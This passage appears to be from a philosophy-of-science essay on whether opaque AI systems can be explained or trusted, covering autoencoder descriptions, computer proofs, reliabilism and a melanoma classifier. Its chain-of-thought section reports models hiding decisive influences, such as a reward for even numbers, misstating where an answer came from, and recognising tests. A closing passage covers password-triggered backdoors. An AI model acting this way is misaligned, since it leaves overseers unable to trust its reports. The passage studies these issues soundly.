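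Descriptions can be useful despite being inaccurate. Šekrst and Geld (2026) argue in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* that successful reconstruction shows only that a description identifies the activation. Suppose the verbaliser names the wrong king whenever a text concerns a certain Korean dynasty. The reconstructor can learn that this name goes with that dynasty and rebuild the vector well despite the error. A passport number likewise identifies a traveller without describing them. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) cites an early case in which descriptions picked out the right activation from 1,000 candidates 95.7% of the time, although simple linear probes were better at classifying the same activations.

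Interventions give some evidence that the descriptions capture something the model uses. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues took a description of Opus 4.6's activity partway through a couplet, changed "rabbit" to "mouse" along with related words, and used the reconstructor to turn both versions into vectors. Adding the difference between the vectors to the model's activity changed the rhyme as intended about half the time. Šekrst and Geld argue in response to a similar experiment that the added vector may simply work like an extra instruction in the prompt. If so, the intervention shows that the state affects the output, but not that the description of the state is correct.

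Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders*, added and subtracted activations, as in "king minus man plus woman". The resulting descriptions mostly named the target word but rarely mentioned the subtracted word. They seem to describe the result of a computation better than the steps that produced it.

### A proof too long to read

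An explanation that only a machine can follow raises a problem that mathematicians have argued about since the 1970s. Appel and Haken proved the four-colour theorem by assuming that some map needs five colours and considering the smallest such map. They showed that this map must contain at least one of a set of configurations, and used a computer to check that each of these leads to a contradiction. People can follow the argument but not the computer's checking.

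In 1979 the philosopher Thomas Tymoczko argued that the computer-assisted proof of the four-colour theorem changed what counts as a proof. As Secco and Pereira (2017) reconstruct his argument in *Proofs Versus Experiments*, a traditional proof convinces people, can be put into a formal language, and is surveyable, meaning mathematicians can look it over and check it. The four-colour proof isn't surveyable. Tymoczko concluded that running the program is an experiment that fills a gap in the proof, so mathematicians know the theorem partly from experience, as physicists know their results.

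Tymoczko's critics found this less revolutionary than he did. Teller thought he had confused a proof with the checking of a proof, since an argument too hard for one mathematician to follow is still a proof in the ordinary sense. Detlefsen and Luker pointed out that calculation by hand also rests on experience, because people have to trust that they made no slips. According to Appel, listeners over 40 in one early audience could not believe that a proof by computer was correct, while those under 40 could not believe that a proof with 700 pages of hand calculations was correct.

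Secco and Pereira borrow a distinction between local and global surveyability. A proof is locally surveyable if someone can check every step, and globally surveyable if someone can grasp why the steps prove the theorem. People can survey the four-colour proof globally but not locally, while Beisbart's super-scientist Susan could survey her simulation locally but not globally. The division is older than electronic computers. *On Epistemic Opacity in Computing and the Division of Labor* recalls the mathematical tables of revolutionary France, for which many people did sums without needing to understand the whole, while a leading mathematician could survey the process.

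Mathematicians who can check every line of an AI-generated proof may still not learn how anyone could have found it, or which related problems the same idea would solve. Schliesser (2026), in *In the Next Great Transformation AI will not eliminate genuine expertise*, discusses remarks by the mathematician Terence Tao, who compares an AI system that reaches a proof to a helicopter that drops people at their destination. People who walk there learn about the surrounding country, including the dead ends. Tao also complains that AI tools don't accurately indicate how confident one should be in their answers.

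An AI system's explanation of a network could have too many steps to check and no outline that a person could grasp. Suppose such a system concludes that a bank's loan model ignores place of birth, and an auditor accepts this because the system has usually been right. She may well know that the conclusion is true, and she can ask further questions and repeat the answers. But she can't work out a new case herself or recognise a wrong answer, so it would be odd to say that she understands the loan model. In the notation R(A, T, E, S), she has fewer unexplained questions only if the standard E accepts answers that she can repeat but not defend.

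### When the explainer is opaque too

People often accept explanations they can't follow. Koskinen (2023), in *We Have No Satisfactory Social Epistemology of AI-Based Science*, argues that scientists may rely on an instrument they don't understand as long as somebody understands it, takes responsibility for it, and deserves trust. Trust in her sense is more than reliance because it can be betrayed, which a machine can't do. A court that relies on an expert witness meets this condition, but an auditor who relies on an opaque AI explainer doesn't, because nobody understands how the explainer reached its conclusion.

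The auditor could ask a second AI system to explain the first. If the second is also opaque, she needs a third, and so on. Schliesser expects this problem to become endemic, because machines that check AI systems themselves need diagnosis and repair. He compares it to a ruler who can't observe a whole population and appoints officials, then can't observe the officials and appoints inspectors.

More checkers may still reduce the number of mistakes. If an explainer is wrong in 10% of cases and a checker misses a fifth of those errors, 2% of cases contain an undetected error. A second checker that independently misses a fifth would reduce this to 0.4%. But if both checkers are copies of one model, they may miss exactly the same errors, leaving the figure at 2%. The auditor has to know something about the checkers to tell which case applies.

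The regress stops if people can check an answer without trusting whatever produced it. It takes a while to find two whole numbers greater than 1 whose product is 8,051, but if a machine suggests 83 and 97, one multiplication confirms the answer, however opaque the machine is. Formal proofs work the same way. The search for a proof can be opaque as long as a simple program can check each step of the result against fixed rules. In 2008 Georges Gonthier published such a proof of the four-colour theorem. Mathematicians still have to trust a computer, but the program they rely on is much smaller and has a clear specification.

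Some explanations of networks are also hard to find but easy to check. Researchers took some time to realise that discrete logarithms explain the network that multiplies. If an AI system had proposed the idea, they could have tested it by reordering the numbers and looking for dials. The Russian replies are similar. Other claims are hard to check even if they sound simple, such as the claim that a circuit matches a network on every possible input. Some claims have no agreed test. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues infer from their descriptions that Opus 4.6 sometimes suspects it is being tested. They show that descriptions of this suspicion become rarer when prompts are more realistic, but Šekrst and Geld object that a state that merely registers artificial prompts would change in the same way.

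Checking an answer also shows only whether it is correct, not why. By 1998 the four-colour theorem had two computer proofs, yet Thomas wrote in *An Update on the Four-Color Theorem* that it was "not yet fully understood". A checked answer may be enough for an auditor who needs to know whether a loan model uses place of birth. An engineer who wants to build a better model, or a mathematician who wants to prove the next theorem, has more reason to want an explanation.

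### The reasoning a model writes before it answers

A language model's chain of thought is the reasoning it writes out before its answer. This text can help cause the answer, unlike an explanation written afterwards, because the model takes it as input when it produces the next token. Suppose a model works out 17 × 24 by writing 340 + 68 = 408. To test whether it uses these steps, researchers can change 68 to 78 and let it continue from there. If it now answers 418, its answer depends at least partly on the written sum.

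That wouldn't show that the text is complete. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic tested models' written reasoning for omissions. They gave models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a remark that a professor favours one answer. When a model switched to the suggested answer, the hint had presumably made the difference, so a faithful account should mention it. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning mentioned the hint about 25% of the time, and DeepSeek R1's about 39%.

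The model could easily use these hints without writing anything down. When a problem takes many steps, a model may have to write some of them out, and its text may then be a better guide to its reasoning. The experiment is therefore stronger evidence that a chain of thought can leave out a decisive influence than that it usually misdescribes long calculations. Bauer and colleagues note that in many settings people can learn as much by reading the chain of thought as by using an activation oracle.

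More recent models also leave out important influences. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues asked Opus 4.6 for a random odd number, with instructions indicating that even numbers would earn a reward. The model almost always gave an even number and never mentioned the reward. It always gave an odd number without the reward instructions, which shows that they mattered whether or not one trusts the verbaliser.

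In another case, the researchers gave Opus 4.6 a simple arithmetic problem and a code-running tool rigged to return 492 instead of the correct 491. The model reported 491 without mentioning the discrepancy. The descriptions suggested that it had worked out the answer before it called the tool, and an attribution graph supported this. Its account of where the answer came from was misleading.

They also compared the model's own text with the descriptions on 16 evaluations, to see how often each indicated that the model had recognised a test. The descriptions did so in more than 5% of transcripts on ten of the evaluations, and on seven of those the model's own text never did. In a control set of 50 ordinary coding sessions, the descriptions indicated a test in two (4%), both of which were about designing evaluations. But on a test that tempts the model to blackmail an engineer, the text mentioned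 being tested more often than the descriptions did. The researchers had sampled only 50 tokens from each long response, so they could easily have missed the relevant passage. Neither source is complete, and using the descriptions to check the text means relying on one opaque explainer to check another.

A model may still have an advantage in explaining itself. Karvonen and colleagues cite work by Li and colleagues, who found that models trained to explain their own computations did so better than other models trained to explain the same computations. But this ability came from special training against known answers. Ordinary training rewards a model's reasoning mainly for leading to good answers, and reasoning can do that without fully describing what caused the answer.

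Chains of thought may also become less informative than they are now. In September 2026 OpenAI reported that monitorability, which is roughly how well people can tell what a model is doing from its reasoning, had decreased in GPT-6 Astra. A toolkit T that relies on reading the model's reasoning can therefore explain less about a new model than about its predecessor, even if researchers still have all the same techniques.

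## What can be known about a system without explaining it

If no person or machine can ever explain some systems, how much that matters depends on what people wanted the explanation for. A patient with a suspicious mole mainly wants the right diagnosis, and the doctor may have good reason to believe a classifier's output without knowing how the network arrived at it.

### Trusting a process because it is usually right

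Durán and Formanek's computational reliabilism is an account of when such trust makes sense. It adapts the philosopher Alvin Goldman's 1979 theory that a belief is justified if it comes from a process that tends to produce true beliefs. In their version, a person is justified in believing a computation's result if the computation is reliable in this sense. Goldman compares a reliable process to a good espresso machine. If the machine makes a good cup today, it will probably make another tomorrow, whereas a bad machine makes a good cup only by luck.

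Goldman's theory doesn't require anyone to know that the process is reliable. Durán and Formanek do require reasons for thinking so, because scientists have to defend their methods. Those reasons must also come from reliable methods, and Durán and Formanek admit that they can't say where this chain ends. But their account doesn't require anyone to follow the steps of the computation. They wrote about simulations, and Durán (2026) extends the account to machine learning in *Beyond Transparency*.

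### Evidence about a skin-cancer classifier

Durán and Formanek describe four sources of evidence for reliability. A hypothetical diagnostic classifier that labels photographs of moles "melanoma" or "no melanoma" shows how each might work.

The strongest source is verification and validation. The classifier doesn't solve any equations about skin cancer, so engineers can verify little more than the software around it, for example that the clinic's program resizes photographs in the same way as the training program did. They therefore depend mostly on validation, which compares the outputs with the world. Here that means biopsies of patients whose photographs the network never saw in training. Suppose 1,000 such patients give these results:

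| | Melanoma | No melanoma |
|---|---|---|
| Classifier reports melanoma | 45 | 95 |
| Classifier reports no melanoma | 5 | 855 |

The classifier is correct for 90% of the patients. A program that always reported "no melanoma" would be correct for 95% of them and miss every cancer. A doctor also has more reason to trust the classifier's negative results, which are correct 99.4% of the time, than its positive results, which are correct only 32% of the time.

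It makes little sense to call a classifier reliable without saying what people will conclude from its outputs. Schmidt and Blatt (2026), in *Responsible Assessment of Beliefs Based on Computational Results*, argue that reliability is a property of the person and the computer together. When a rescue robot's screen shows "door, 100%", a beginner may feel certain there is a door, while someone who knows the robot's limits will be more careful.

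Robustness analysis tests whether different models agree. Durán and Formanek cite two simulations of an epidemic in Italy, one of which followed individual people while the other divided the population into connected groups. The simulations agreed closely on the timing, though the second produced a somewhat larger epidemic. Engineers could also train mole classifiers of several designs and compare them, but their agreement is weaker evidence if they all learn from the same photographs. If doctors usually put a ruler beside a mole that worries them, for example, every classifier might learn to detect rulers.

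A record of success and failure can support trust in a technique as well as in a single system, so if similar networks have worked elsewhere, there is some reason to trust the classifier. The clinic can add its own record, but it will notice false alarms more easily than missed cancers. A biopsy reveals the error when the classifier flags a healthy patient, but a patient whose cancer it misses goes home, and the clinic may never connect her later illness with the photograph.

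Finally, dermatologists can judge whether the training photographs resemble the clinic's patients and whether the results are plausible. Durán and Formanek consider expert knowledge weak on its own, though it matters more in fields such as climate science, where validation data are scarce. Expert knowledge is also hard to use with a classifier that outperforms the experts, because either could be wrong when a dermatologist and the classifier disagree.

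### One catastrophe in 10,000 cases

Humphreys objected in a 2020 talk that a success rate does not measure how bad the errors are. *In defense of reliabilist epistemology of algorithms* (Durán, 2025) reports his argument that a very serious error can be reason enough to stop regarding a system as reliable, even if such errors are too rare to change its success rate.

A classifier that is right more often can still do more harm. In an invented example, classifier A is right 99.99% of the time, but each of its errors clears a patient with an advanced cancer that any doctor would have noticed. Classifier B is right only 99% of the time, but its errors lead to nothing worse than an unnecessary appointment. If an error by A does 10,000 times as much harm as an error by B, then A does 100 times as much harm per patient on average.

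Rare errors are also easy to miss. A test on 10,000 patients has a 37% chance of including none of A's failures, and testers would need about 30,000 patients for a 95% chance of seeing at least one. A national programme that checked a million photographs a year would produce about 100 of these failures.

Durán agrees this is a serious problem, but he doesn't think one such error should always end people's trust. He suggests running the computation again under similar conditions. If the error disappears, it was probably bad luck, and the system may still be reliable. If it comes back, the fault is probably systematic. This test would work for an error caused by a cosmic ray flipping a bit. But a trained classifier normally does the same arithmetic each time it receives the same photograph, so it will repeat nearly all its mistakes, and very few of them will count as bad luck.

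When a system makes systematic errors, Durán looks for a flaw in people's grounds for trusting it. These grounds, which he calls reliability indicators, include the system's technical performance, the science built into it and the debate about its results. Some hold only under certain conditions, and people should suspend their trust when those conditions change. Others were never good grounds. Durán's example is a network that its developers claimed could recognise criminals from their faces with about 95% accuracy. The claim rested almost entirely on matching facial traits in two sets of photographs, with no theory of crime behind it. When a better indicator becomes available, people have to adopt it, even if they must then stop believing the outputs. Where an indicator is missing, Durán relies on scientists and the public to notice the problem.

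He accepts that these conditions probably won't cover every case. Most also concern how people should respond once they have found an error or have reason to suspect one, so they don't help the first patient whom classifier A wrongly clears.

Schmidt and Blatt seem to me to answer Humphreys more directly. They argue that the success rate a process needs to count as reliable rises with the moral stakes, and that people may need to set separate limits for false alarms and missed cases. A success rate of 99.99% might be enough for sorting holiday photographs but too low for ruling out advanced cancer. This accounts for the severity of errors without giving up reliabilism, though testers still have to find out how often serious errors occur.

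### Outside the tested conditions

A system with an excellent record can still fail in a new setting. Durán imagines a face-recognition system that works well until people start wearing surgical masks. He recommends that border guards suspend their trust in it until the masks come off or engineers adapt the system. This advice is sensible, and it is easy to follow in this case because everyone can see the masks and the guards may know that the system measures distances between the eyes, nose and mouth.

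The engineers of the Ariane 5 rocket reused navigation software that had worked on Ariane 4 without adequately checking that it suited the new rocket. During the launch, the value for horizontal velocity became too large for the software to store in a 16-bit format. The rocket went off course and destroyed itself after about 37 seconds. Durán thinks that the engineers had relied on the wrong indicator and that formal verification would have revealed the error.

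Some programs have limits that can be found by checking the code, but a trained network has no line of code that sets out which changes in its input it can handle. If a mole classifier relies on rulers in the photographs, it may fail at a clinic that doesn't use them. Doctors there have no particular reason to stop trusting it unless someone has discovered what the classifier relies on, which would be a partial explanation.

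They could instead test the classifier again at every new clinic. This requires no explanation, but it requires new biopsies, and someone has to recognise that the setting is new in a way that matters, which isn't always obvious. NarxCare, a system that estimates patients' risk of misusing opioids, wrongly flagged a patient, Kathryn, because it had counted her pets' prescriptions as hers. Patients have always had pets, so the error didn't come from a change in the setting. Durán recommends that doctors cross-check important outputs like this one against the patient's history. That could have caught the error, but only by showing the doctors why the system had flagged her.

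### Control without explanation

Scientists often want more from a system than correct outputs. In *Epistemic Control and the Normativity of Machine Learning-Based Science*, Ratti (2026) examines how far they can keep control of research that uses machine learning. For Ratti, control has two conditions, each of which can be met to varying degrees. "Tracking" means the tool behaves in line with the field's standards and scientists can establish that it does. "Tracing" means at least one scientist can follow how the tool works in terms the field accepts.

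Humphreys feared that opaque networks would push people out of the centre of science. Ratti thinks that whether they do depends on what the scientists are trying to achieve. Biologists who want to explain the mechanism of a cancer have to match the parts of a model to biological entities and processes, which Ratti considers impossible for the large models that predict best. Biologists who only want to sort tumours into molecular types can compare the model's classes with clinical and laboratory measurements. They also still decide much else, including which data to use and whether a missed tumour should count for more than a false alarm.

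Even sorting carries some risk. Ratti notes that a network may classify cancer images by non-medical information left in them by mistake, much as the tank network relied on the weather. Good results on similar images won't reveal this.

Ratti also warns that tools can change what scientists try to do. If networks predict well but don't provide mechanisms, biologists who use them may gradually put prediction first. Permanent opacity could then leave a field without explanations, with little protest, because fewer people would be looking for them.

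### Can an opaque model explain the world?

Sullivan (2022) argues in *Understanding from Machine Learning Models* that people can use a model to understand the world without understanding the model itself. She starts with Thomas Schelling's model of segregation, which he first ran with two kinds of coin on a checkerboard. A coin moves to the nearest empty square if more than 70% of its neighbours are of the other kind. After enough moves the board is segregated, even though each coin would stay where it was if only 30% of its neighbours were of its own kind.

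People can use the model to understand segregation without knowing which programming language a later version uses, but according to Sullivan, they do need evidence that real families move for reasons like those in the model. Without it, the model shows only how segregation could happen. Sullivan calls this lack of evidence "link uncertainty" and thinks that it, rather than opacity, is the main limit on what people can understand from deep networks.

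Beisbart, in *Digging deeper with deep learning?*, is more doubtful. He considers a scientist who can train and run a weather-forecasting network but knows little about how it works inside. She can argue that there will be a storm because the inputs are correct and the weather depends on them in the way the network computes. This may be a good prediction, but she can't tell whether the network's computation involves a law, a cause or a mechanism, so she has no explanation of the storm that she could accept or use. By contrast, a conventional weather simulation contains the equations of fluid motion, which explain many other things.

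Sullivan proposes collecting more evidence for the link between a model and the phenomenon, but scientists need to know what they are linking. Sociologists know the rule that Schelling's coins follow, so they can test whether people behave that way. With a deep network, scientists may not know the rule. Beisbart discusses a network that recovered Newton's law of gravitation from the orbits of the planets. He calls this a case of "explanation in, explanation out", and it is a weak counterexample because the researchers had already built Newton's second and third laws into the network.

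He accepts that opaque models can teach scientists something. In one study he cites, researchers ran a machine-learning model of the climate with and without human influence, and it reproduced the observed warming only when they included human influence. If the model is accurate, this is evidence that people have caused at least some of the warming. Such an experiment can identify a cause, but it reveals much less about how the cause works.

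### What a good record cannot provide

A good track record may be all anyone needs for a prediction in a stable setting, but it is less useful when something goes wrong. The computer scientist Judea Pearl, whom Durán quotes, writes that when deep learning fails, "you don't have a clue about what went wrong". The fault may be in the program, the method or a change in the environment.

Suppose the mole classifier misses 12 melanomas in a month. If all 12 photographs came from one camera, engineers can replace the camera and test again without learning how the network works inside. If the photographs have nothing obvious in common, the engineers can retrain the network on them, but they won't know which melanomas it would still miss. Even people who judge a system by its reliability therefore need some idea of where its errors might come from. For this reason, Schmidt and Blatt want developers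 to give independent certifiers a list of a system's main components, design choices and expected problems.

Some people doubt that reliability can replace explanation in every sensitive use. If a bank tells a rejected loan applicant that its system is right 95% of the time, it has given a reason for its own confidence but nothing that she could dispute. The system may have used an old debt that she has since repaid, or used her address as a proxy for her place of birth. She could find this out without knowing how the system works internally. The bank could correct the debt or change the address, run the application again, and tell her whether the decision changed.

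Ruling out hidden behaviour is much harder. The estimate that 30,000 patients would probably reveal classifier A's failures assumes that the failures occur at random among ordinary patients. It doesn't apply to a model that misbehaves only when it receives a secret password, because random tests would almost certainly never include the password. More testing may not help if a model detects tests and behaves well in them. Suzuki and Wang advise explaining only the behaviour that matters, but regulators can't do that for behaviour they don't know exists.

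They can still limit the damage by restricting what the system can do. If someone hid such a password in the mole classifier, it could cause a wrong diagnosis, but a program that can only output "melanoma" or "no melanoma" can't break into another company's computers.
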